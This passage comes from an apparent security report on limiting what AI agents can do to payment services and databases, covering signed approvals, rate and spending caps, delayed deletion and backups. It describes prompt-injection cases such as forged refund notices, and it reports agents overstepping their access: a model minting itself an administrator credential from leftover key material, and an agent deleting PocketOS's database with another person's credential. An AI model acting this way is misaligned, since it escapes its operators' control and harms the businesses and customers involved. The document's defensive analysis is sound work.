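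A language model could translate the user's request into exact limits. But if the same model also carries out the request, a planted instruction might cause it to write a broader permission for itself. The shop could use fixed templates for common tasks, which are easier to verify but don't cover unusual requests. It could also ask the user to approve the limits, although most users don't want to read a list of permissions before buying a plane ticket.

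An approval can also outlast its task, because its token expires at a set time whether or not the task is finished. Suppose the approval for the chair lasts an hour and the customer withdraws the complaint after five minutes. The payment service will accept the approval for another 55 minutes unless the shop cancels it and the service checks for cancellations. A ten-minute token shortens this period, but it may expire while the agent is still waiting for a photograph.

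### What a valid signature doesn't show

A signature shows that someone or something with the right key approved specific data. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof that a person understood and intended the result, which no current token provides. They argue that more cryptography can't provide that proof, because a language model interprets what the person approved before the agent acts.

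Suppose a staff member tells the shop's agent to "refund everyone who got a broken chair from the March delivery" and signs that instruction. The agent decides that 60 orders qualify, but 20 of those customers received undamaged chairs. The system can produce 60 valid tokens, each with an unbroken chain of signatures back to the staff member. The signatures would help an investigator discover what happened, but the payment service would still have paid 20 refunds nobody intended.

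The shop can reduce this problem by asking for approval after the agent has chosen the orders. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the person the exact action, its recipient and the sources that influenced it, and letting them narrow the action. A staff member who sees 60 order numbers could catch some of the mistakes. But a convincing forged receipt can also fool a person into giving a genuine signature.

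The signature's value also depends on which program holds the key. If the harness signs automatically whenever the model outputs a claim that a person has agreed, the signature proves only that the harness ran. A better approval system would run outside the agent's environment and sign only after a staff member logs in and confirms the refund.

### If the issuer is compromised

All six checks on the chair's refund depend on the issuer. Someone who steals the approval system's signing key can create a token for any order and amount, with the right destination, a new expiry time and a key of their own. OpenAI's July incident showed that agents can do this, when one of the company's models used signing-key material left by earlier agents to make itself an administrator credential. Dantuluri and Sundi exclude this case by assuming the issuer is sound.

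Short expiry times don't help against this thief, who can make a new token whenever one expires. The shop has to replace the key, and the payment service has to reject everything signed with the old key. That includes genuine approvals, so some customers will wait longer for their money.

The token's design affects how many places a thief could steal the signing key from. With public-key signatures, the payment service holds only the public key, so a break-in there doesn't let anyone forge approvals. The demonstration systems in both experiments used a shared secret instead, so any component that could check a token could also create one. That is reasonable in a small test, but risky if several companies have to hold the secret.

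The payment service can also limit what it accepts from each issuer. It might accept the shop's signature only for that shop's orders, so a stolen key wouldn't endanger other shops. For large refunds, it could require signatures from two systems with separate administrators, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege.

A resource can refuse a request even when its token passes verification. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that an authorization server decides what to grant, while the MCP server still enforces its own local policy. In Safin and colleagues' experiment, such a policy was the only check that still worked once the attacker had the signing secret.

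## What limits can a resource enforce itself, and what do they miss?

A payment service or a database can enforce its own rules without information about the agent's task. But each rule limits only one kind of harm, so the owner has to consider the worst that an allowed request could do.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives similar advice in a 2026 guide to agent access. It tells customers to assume that an agent might use any permission it holds, because engineers can list an agent's tools but can't predict which ones it will use. With an ordinary program, they can read the code and list every request it might make. AWS therefore advises customers to grant an agent permissions according to how much damage they could accept.

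### Rules on single objects

The simplest limit applies to one object. For example, the payment service refuses to refund more than the original charge. An AWS customer can let an agent read the files in one folder but not delete them or open any other folder.

AWS customers can also protect the resource with rules that apply to callers from any organisation. These rules still apply if there is a mistake in the agent's own permissions. A program can also request temporary credentials with an extra policy attached. The agent can then do only what both its normal permissions and the extra policy allow.

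Rules that apply to one object at a time don't limit how many objects an agent can act on. For example, an agent could refund every order a shop has ever received without breaking a rule that no refund may exceed the original charge.

### Rate limits and the token bucket

A rate limit restricts how many requests a resource accepts in a given time. According to *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025), a provider has to decide how much of the service each request uses up, whether to count requests by network address, key or user, and over what interval to count them.

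A common method is the token bucket. Its tokens are only counters and have nothing to do with the credentials of the same name.

1. The bucket holds at most b tokens. In the worst case, it is full when the requests begin.
2. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r, and any that don't fit are lost.
3. Each request takes one token. If none are left, the service refuses the request or makes it wait.

At the start of any period, the bucket contains at most b tokens. Over a period of length t, at most rt more arrive. Every request that passes uses one up, so:

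requests passed in time t ≤ b + rt

A rate limit with a capacity of 20 and a refill rate of 10 an hour lets an agent send 20 refunds at once but no more than 100 in an eight-hour day.

Wroclawski's *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (1997), an internet standard, applies the same bound to data. It covers network equipment that is meant to give some traffic the quality it would get on a lightly loaded network. The sender declares b and r in advance, and each machine on the path must protect other senders' traffic if the sender exceeds them. A machine must not rely on the sender or any upstream machine to have already limited the traffic. The owner of a payment service could adopt that rule with little change.

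Wroclawski also points out that traffic can exceed the limit even when nobody has misbehaved, because queues along the path bunch it together. The same can happen to refunds if the shop's tool server stops for an hour and then sends all the ones it has saved up. The payment service then receives in one minute the refunds that the harness approved over an hour, so the capacity b has to leave room for such bursts.

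#### Why a rate limit doesn't bound severity

The formula counts requests and ignores what they do. If the most harmful request the service accepts costs M dollars, the bound on the total loss is:

loss in time t ≤ M × (b + rt)

The 100 refunds in the example cost at most $5,000 if each refund is capped at $50, and at most $400,000 if the cap is $4,000. A single request deleted PocketOS's database, so any rate limit that allowed even one deletion would have allowed it. A rate limit is therefore useful mainly alongside a rule on single objects that keeps M small.

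The service can also limit requests by their size. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a variation that takes one token per byte instead of one per message. A payment service could take one token per dollar, which would turn the rate limit into a spending cap. *Handling Overload*, a chapter in Google's book on running large services, describes how Google learned that requests per second is often a poor measure of load, because some requests take far more work than others. Google usually measures processor time instead.

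This works for money and processor time because both have a natural unit, which deletions lack. A few megabytes of bookings can be worth more to a company than a huge archive of old logs, and the database host has no field that records the difference.

### 200 sessions that each obey the rule

Suppose the shop's gateway allows up to 20 refunds of $50 per session (one conversation with a customer), for a total of $1,000. Then a forged notice about a new refund policy reaches the agent in 200 sessions within an hour, and the agent issues every refund it can. The gateway lets through 4,000 refunds worth $200,000 because no single session exceeds the limit.

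The gateway counts by session, so anyone who can open more sessions gets a larger allowance. The payment service can instead count by the shop's account, because an agent can't create more shop accounts. With an account-wide cap of $5,000 an hour, the service stops after 100 refunds of $50.

The hourly cap slows the loss but doesn't end it. If nobody notices and the agent keeps resending refused refunds, the payments resume as soon as the cap allows. A daily cap gives staff more time to notice.

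| Limits in force | Paid in the first hour | Paid in the first day | Time to pay out all $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 refunds of $50 per session | $200,000 | $200,000 | Within the hour |
| Also $5,000 an hour for the account | $5,000 | $120,000 | About 40 hours |
| Also $20,000 a day for the account | $5,000 | $20,000 | About 10 days |

How much an agent can refund also depends on how the service measures an hour. If the count restarts on the hour, an agent can issue $5,000 in refunds at 1:59 and another $5,000 at 2:00. A token bucket with a capacity of $5,000 and a refill rate of $5,000 an hour has the same problem, because the capacity plus an hour's refill comes to $10,000. To keep every 60-minute period at or below $5,000, the service could set the capacity to $1,000 and the refill rate to $4,000 an hour, or it could check the total from the past 60 minutes before allowing each new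 refund.

All the payment service's machines also have to share one count. If ten machines each keep their own, the real cap is $50,000. To avoid this problem, Google adds up each customer's usage across all its machines in real time and sends the resulting limits back to the machines, which took a significant amount of code.

#### The same cap during a recall

On an ordinary day the shop's agent issues about 200 refunds. If they average $40 and are spread over ten hours, that is $800 an hour, well below the cap. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a $50 lamp and 600 customers request refunds within three hours.

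The shop owes them $30,000. Under the hourly cap, the payment service can pay 100 of them an hour, so 300 customers are still waiting when the requests stop coming, and the last is paid after six hours. Under the daily cap, it pays only 400 that day, and the other 200 wait until the next. If the service refuses the extra requests instead of holding them, the agent has to track which ones to retry. If the forged notice arrives on the day of the recall, the false refunds use up the allowance and the customers with recalled lamps get nothing. A cap therefore gives an attacker a way to block honest refunds.

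The shop could ask for a higher cap before it announces the recall. A staff member should make the request through a channel the agent can't use, because a cap doesn't limit an agent that can raise it. The increase should also expire automatically, so that it doesn't go unreviewed like the control Citigroup loosened.

### Overload and retries

When a resource refuses requests, many callers try again, and the resource has to deal with those retries too. Google's engineers have long experience of this with ordinary software.

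Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a database so overloaded that it returns errors. Three layers of software sit above it, and each makes up to four attempts at a request. One user click can then produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. Attempts could multiply in the same way for an agent if the tool server, the harness and the model each try a failed refund four times.

In Google's design, only the layer directly above the one that refused may retry. If that layer gives up, it returns an error that means "don't retry" to the other layers. Each request gets at most three attempts, but that limit alone could let traffic almost triple. Each client therefore also keeps retries below 10% of its requests, which holds traffic to about 1.1 times the original level.

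Refusing a request takes work too, and a server can become overloaded mainly by refusing. Google's clients therefore slow themselves down. Each one records how many requests it attempted in the past two minutes and how many the server accepted, and drops new requests before sending them with probability:

max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))

Google usually sets K to 2, so a client that attempted 300 requests and had 100 accepted drops about a third of its new requests. When the server accepts everything, the client drops nothing.

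This scheme works only if clients cooperate, and Microsoft's guidance on limiting traffic lists that dependence as a risk. A misbehaving agent may run in a harness without the rule, or may write a script that ignores it. Google doesn't rely on its clients to cooperate, even though many of them are its own programs. It expects each server to keep working at the rate it was built for when requests arrive at twice that rate or more, and preferably even at ten times that rate. Upstream restraint saves the server from wasted work, and the server's own limit keeps it running when that restraint fails. Microsoft also says that a limit placed only at the system's entrance protects the entrance but pushes the overload deeper into the system.

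When the payment service refuses a refund, it should give the reason. An agent that receives only "error" can't tell whether a later attempt could work. It may work if the shop has reached its hourly limit, but it won't if the refund exceeds the original charge.

### Payment systems built for agents

Companies that let agents spend money have mostly put the limits with the issuer, which provides a payment card and approves each charge, or the signer, which holds the secret key that authorises transfers of a digital currency. No payment can go ahead without the issuer or signer, so an agent that escapes its sandbox still can't avoid the limit unless it obtains the key or another card.

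*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and sell, recommends this separation between the model that decides and the system that holds the money. It also notes that limits are hard to set, because loose ones permit large unauthorised payments and tight ones stop legitimate work. Some digital currencies can enforce limits in the shared ledger itself. These limits are hard to tamper with, but changing one takes time and requires a fee.

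Products differ in what they count:

| Product | Limits |
|---|---|
| Coinbase's wallets for agents | Per payment and per session |
| AWS's AgentCore payments | A maximum amount and an expiry time for each session |
| Circle's wallets for agents | Per payment, day, week and month |
| Stripe's cards for agents | Cards that work once, and a limit across all of one cardholder's cards |

According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets*, the model never has access to the signing keys. In *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, AWS says it enforces session limits outside the agent's code. Both protect the limit from the agent, but a session limit alone has the same weakness as the shop's gateway. Anyone running many sessions also needs a limit on total spending across them. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* offers a total spending limit across a cardholder's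 cards.

Circle, which issues digital versions of the dollar and the euro, gives an example with caps of 100 per payment, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. An agent that spent as much as it could would reach the weekly cap on the fourth day. The weekly and monthly caps matter because the daily cap alone would allow about 15,000 a month.

Wirex, a payments company, gives its agent a separate bank account and card. According to The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent*, Wirex checks every card payment against the user's limits, which the agent can't change. A payment outside the limits waits for the user's approval. A separate account could also limit the loss to the money in it, but only if the agent can't refill it from the user's own account.

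A spending limit doesn't stop bad purchases that fall below it. For example, a $100 limit allows an $80 order from a fake online store. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that some payment executives are already seeing more returns and more fraud from agents' purchases, including orders from fake stores that never deliver. The customer may bear the loss, since some banks plan to treat letting an agent use a card like lending the card to a friend.

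One-time cards also have drawbacks for merchants. Stripe's payment wallet, Link, can create a virtual card for exactly the purchase amount and then charge the customer's real card. Card networks classify the virtual card as a commercial card, so merchants pay higher fees on average. Some merchants also find returns harder to process because the card used for the purchase no longer exists.

### Approval through a channel the agent can't use

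A resource can let a person make exceptions to its limits if the agent can't impersonate that person. In Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the agent receives a one-time card only after the user approves the purchase in Link. Circle emails a single-use code to the user before it changes a spending limit.

Email is a weak way to send the code for some agents. People often give a personal assistant access to their inbox so that it can answer messages, which also lets it read the code. An app on the user's phone is safer if the agent can't control the phone. The resource owner usually can't check whether the agent has access to the inbox or the phone, so this control still depends partly on how someone set up the agent.

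### Delayed and reversible deletion

A resource can accept a request and delay its effect, whereas a monitor at the edge of a sandbox can hold an action before it leaves. Railway waits 48 hours before carrying out a customer's request to delete a volume or a whole project. Abdelwahab describes the aim as making "the destructive thing slow" and the recoverable thing fast.

The delay gives someone time to cancel a deletion if they find out about it soon enough. Railway emails a link for restoring the volume, but a deletion on Friday evening becomes permanent on Sunday evening, and a small company may not read its email over the weekend. The owner should therefore choose a delay longer than the longest period when nobody is working. An agent's credential also shouldn't be able to shorten the delay or cancel the email.

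Delaying a deletion can mislead the caller. meirelon, the Railway customer who kept repeating deletions because the queued volume was still listed, had been left with an unused volume after moving a database to another region. The customer tried to delete it with Railway's command-line tool and then through the API, then attached it to a new service and deleted it again. Finally, the customer deleted the service itself, first from the command line and then through the dashboard. The dashboard shows volumes only alongside their services, so the customer couldn't see the queued volume there and could cancel its deletion only through the emailed link.

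Nothing was lost, and the volume cost about two cents a month. But the customer moved from deleting a volume to deleting the service attached to it, and an agent that did the same might attach the volume to a service that people were using.

A delay is also unwelcome when someone has a good reason to delete something immediately, such as a file containing leaked passwords. The resource can allow immediate deletion in these cases if a person approves it.

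### Backups under separate authority

If a deletion becomes permanent, the owner needs a copy that the agent couldn't delete. Storing it on another machine isn't enough if the same credential works on both. PocketOS recovered its data from "disaster backups" that its token gave no power over.

A backup limits the loss to whatever changed since the last good copy. With a nightly backup, the shop could lose up to a day's orders, or more if the damage is hard to notice. Suppose an agent starts overwriting delivery addresses with wrong ones, and the backup system keeps copies for seven days. If staff discover the problem on the tenth day, every remaining copy will contain wrong addresses. Keeping one copy a month for a year would solve this at a modest cost.

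A backup can't bring back money that has left the account. People also need to practise restoring it, because a copy nobody can find during an emergency doesn't shorten the outage.

### Rules that apply only to agents

Limits that are sensible for an agent can be a nuisance to people, so AWS lets customers write rules that apply only to agents' requests. AWS runs several MCP servers for its customers, including one that gives agents access to more than 15,000 AWS operations. AWS explained in March 2026 how a request passes through them:

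1. The MCP server confirms who is calling.
2. It adds two marks to the request. The first, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, shows that the request came through one of these servers, and the second, `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, gives the server's name.
3. It forwards the request to the service that holds the resource. That service decides whether to allow it, using the customer's own rules, which can refer to the marks.

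A company can therefore deny requests to delete stored files whenever the first mark is present. A developer can still delete a file directly, but the developer's agent can't delete it through the MCP server, even though both use the same permissions. AWS adds the marks itself, so the caller can't forge them. A company that runs its own MCP server has to program the server to add a label and trust that nobody has altered that program.

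The rule has a large gap, which AWS points out. Many coding agents can run commands and scripts on the developer's computer. Requests made this way go straight to AWS with the developer's credentials and carry no mark, so the rule against deletions doesn't apply to them. The agent doesn't have to disguise anything, because a script it runs looks like any other script. AWS advises customers to rely on narrow permissions here, since a credential without permission to delete can't be used to delete by any route. Customers can also remove the agent's ability to run commands.

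The weakness comes from treating every unmarked request as a person's. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would instead allow deletion only with positive evidence that a person made the request. But that would break the scripts that many companies run every night to delete old files. AWS also recommends giving each type of agent its own identity, labelled as an agent's. The agent then carries that identity whichever route it takes, unless it finds and uses somebody else's credential, as the agent at PocketOS did.

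Banks also have difficulty detecting agents that use customers' card numbers. JPMorgan Chase has been blocking such agents, but executives at other large banks told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that spotting agents and shutting them off is difficult or impossible. A limit that has to hold should therefore apply to every caller, as Railway's 48-hour delay does, whether the caller is an agent, a script or an engineer.

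#### Rules that stop working

Rules for agents can also stop working without anyone changing them. AWS used to have separate permissions for using its MCP servers, and customers could deny those permissions to keep agents out. AWS has since simplified the system, and its documentation now warns that the old rules "no longer have any effect" and gives a replacement. A company that missed the warning would still have a rule that appeared to block agents but no longer did.

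The new rules are easy to get wrong. In March, AWS published a sample meant to stop agents from using a service through any MCP server except that service's own. It denied every request whose second mark wasn't the right server's name. But a request that a person sends directly has no second mark, and AWS treats a missing mark as "not equal", so the sample would have blocked people as well. The April version denies a request only if it also came through an MCP server.

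Rules set in different places can also become inconsistent. Before Christmas, the shop might raise its gateway's limit from 20 refunds per session to 40 and forget to tell the payment service, which then refuses genuine refunds on the busiest day of the year. After that, the shop may ask for a cap high enough to avoid ever repeating the problem, which would stop very little. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because developers add them as an agent gains new tools and rarely remove the old ones. AWS recommends reviewing them every quarter.

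### Harm within every limit

An agent can do a lot of damage without exceeding any cap. If dishonest customers persuade the shop's agent to issue ten false refunds of $40 a day, the shop loses $400 a day, or $146,000 a year. Ordinary variation in the shop's 200 daily refunds would hide them. Mao and colleagues conclude that the most damaging campaigns are often cumulative rather than spectacular, although they base this partly on constructed scenarios. Limiting totals over longer periods helps, as does limiting each customer's total, but fraudsters can open new customer accounts.

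A cap on one resource also doesn't limit what an agent does at another. If the shop's agent can spend through five services that each allow $5,000 an hour, it can spend $25,000 an hour. Agents are also gaining access to more resources at once. Until June 2026, a developer had to stop the session and restart the MCP server to switch an agent between AWS accounts. AWS (2026) removed that step, so an agent can now work in several accounts within one conversation. An agent that confuses a test account with a live one can still name the wrong account in a request, though AWS writes that there is "no risk of commands reaching the wrong account" because each request names its account. The restart would have given the developer a chance to notice the mistake.

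The payment service has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it serves 1,000 shops, each with a cap of $5,000 an hour, and many of their agents run on the same model. If one forged notice works on the agents at every shop, the service could pay out $5 million in an hour while each shop stays within its cap. In an example from Google, a service with 10,000 processors gives four customers limits that add up to 13,000, because they are unlikely to all need their full share at once. That is reasonable when customers behave independently, but agents that share a model may not. The payment service therefore also needs a limit or an alert on its total payouts.

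Disclosure is the hardest harm to limit at the resource. Delaying a deletion can protect data because the original is still there, but nobody can recall a copy that has left. A database can cap how much an agent reads, but it must count records rather than requests because one request can return a whole table. Even with a cap of 100 records a day, an agent could send out 100 customers' addresses before the database refused further reads. AWS suggests accepting requests only from expected networks. This stops a thief who uses a stolen credential from another network, but an agent on the expected network can read a file and send it out through another service.

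The resource can avoid this by returning less. The shop's agent needs an order's status and expected date to answer questions about deliveries. If the customer file returned only those, an agent fooled by a supplier's message would have no addresses to send.
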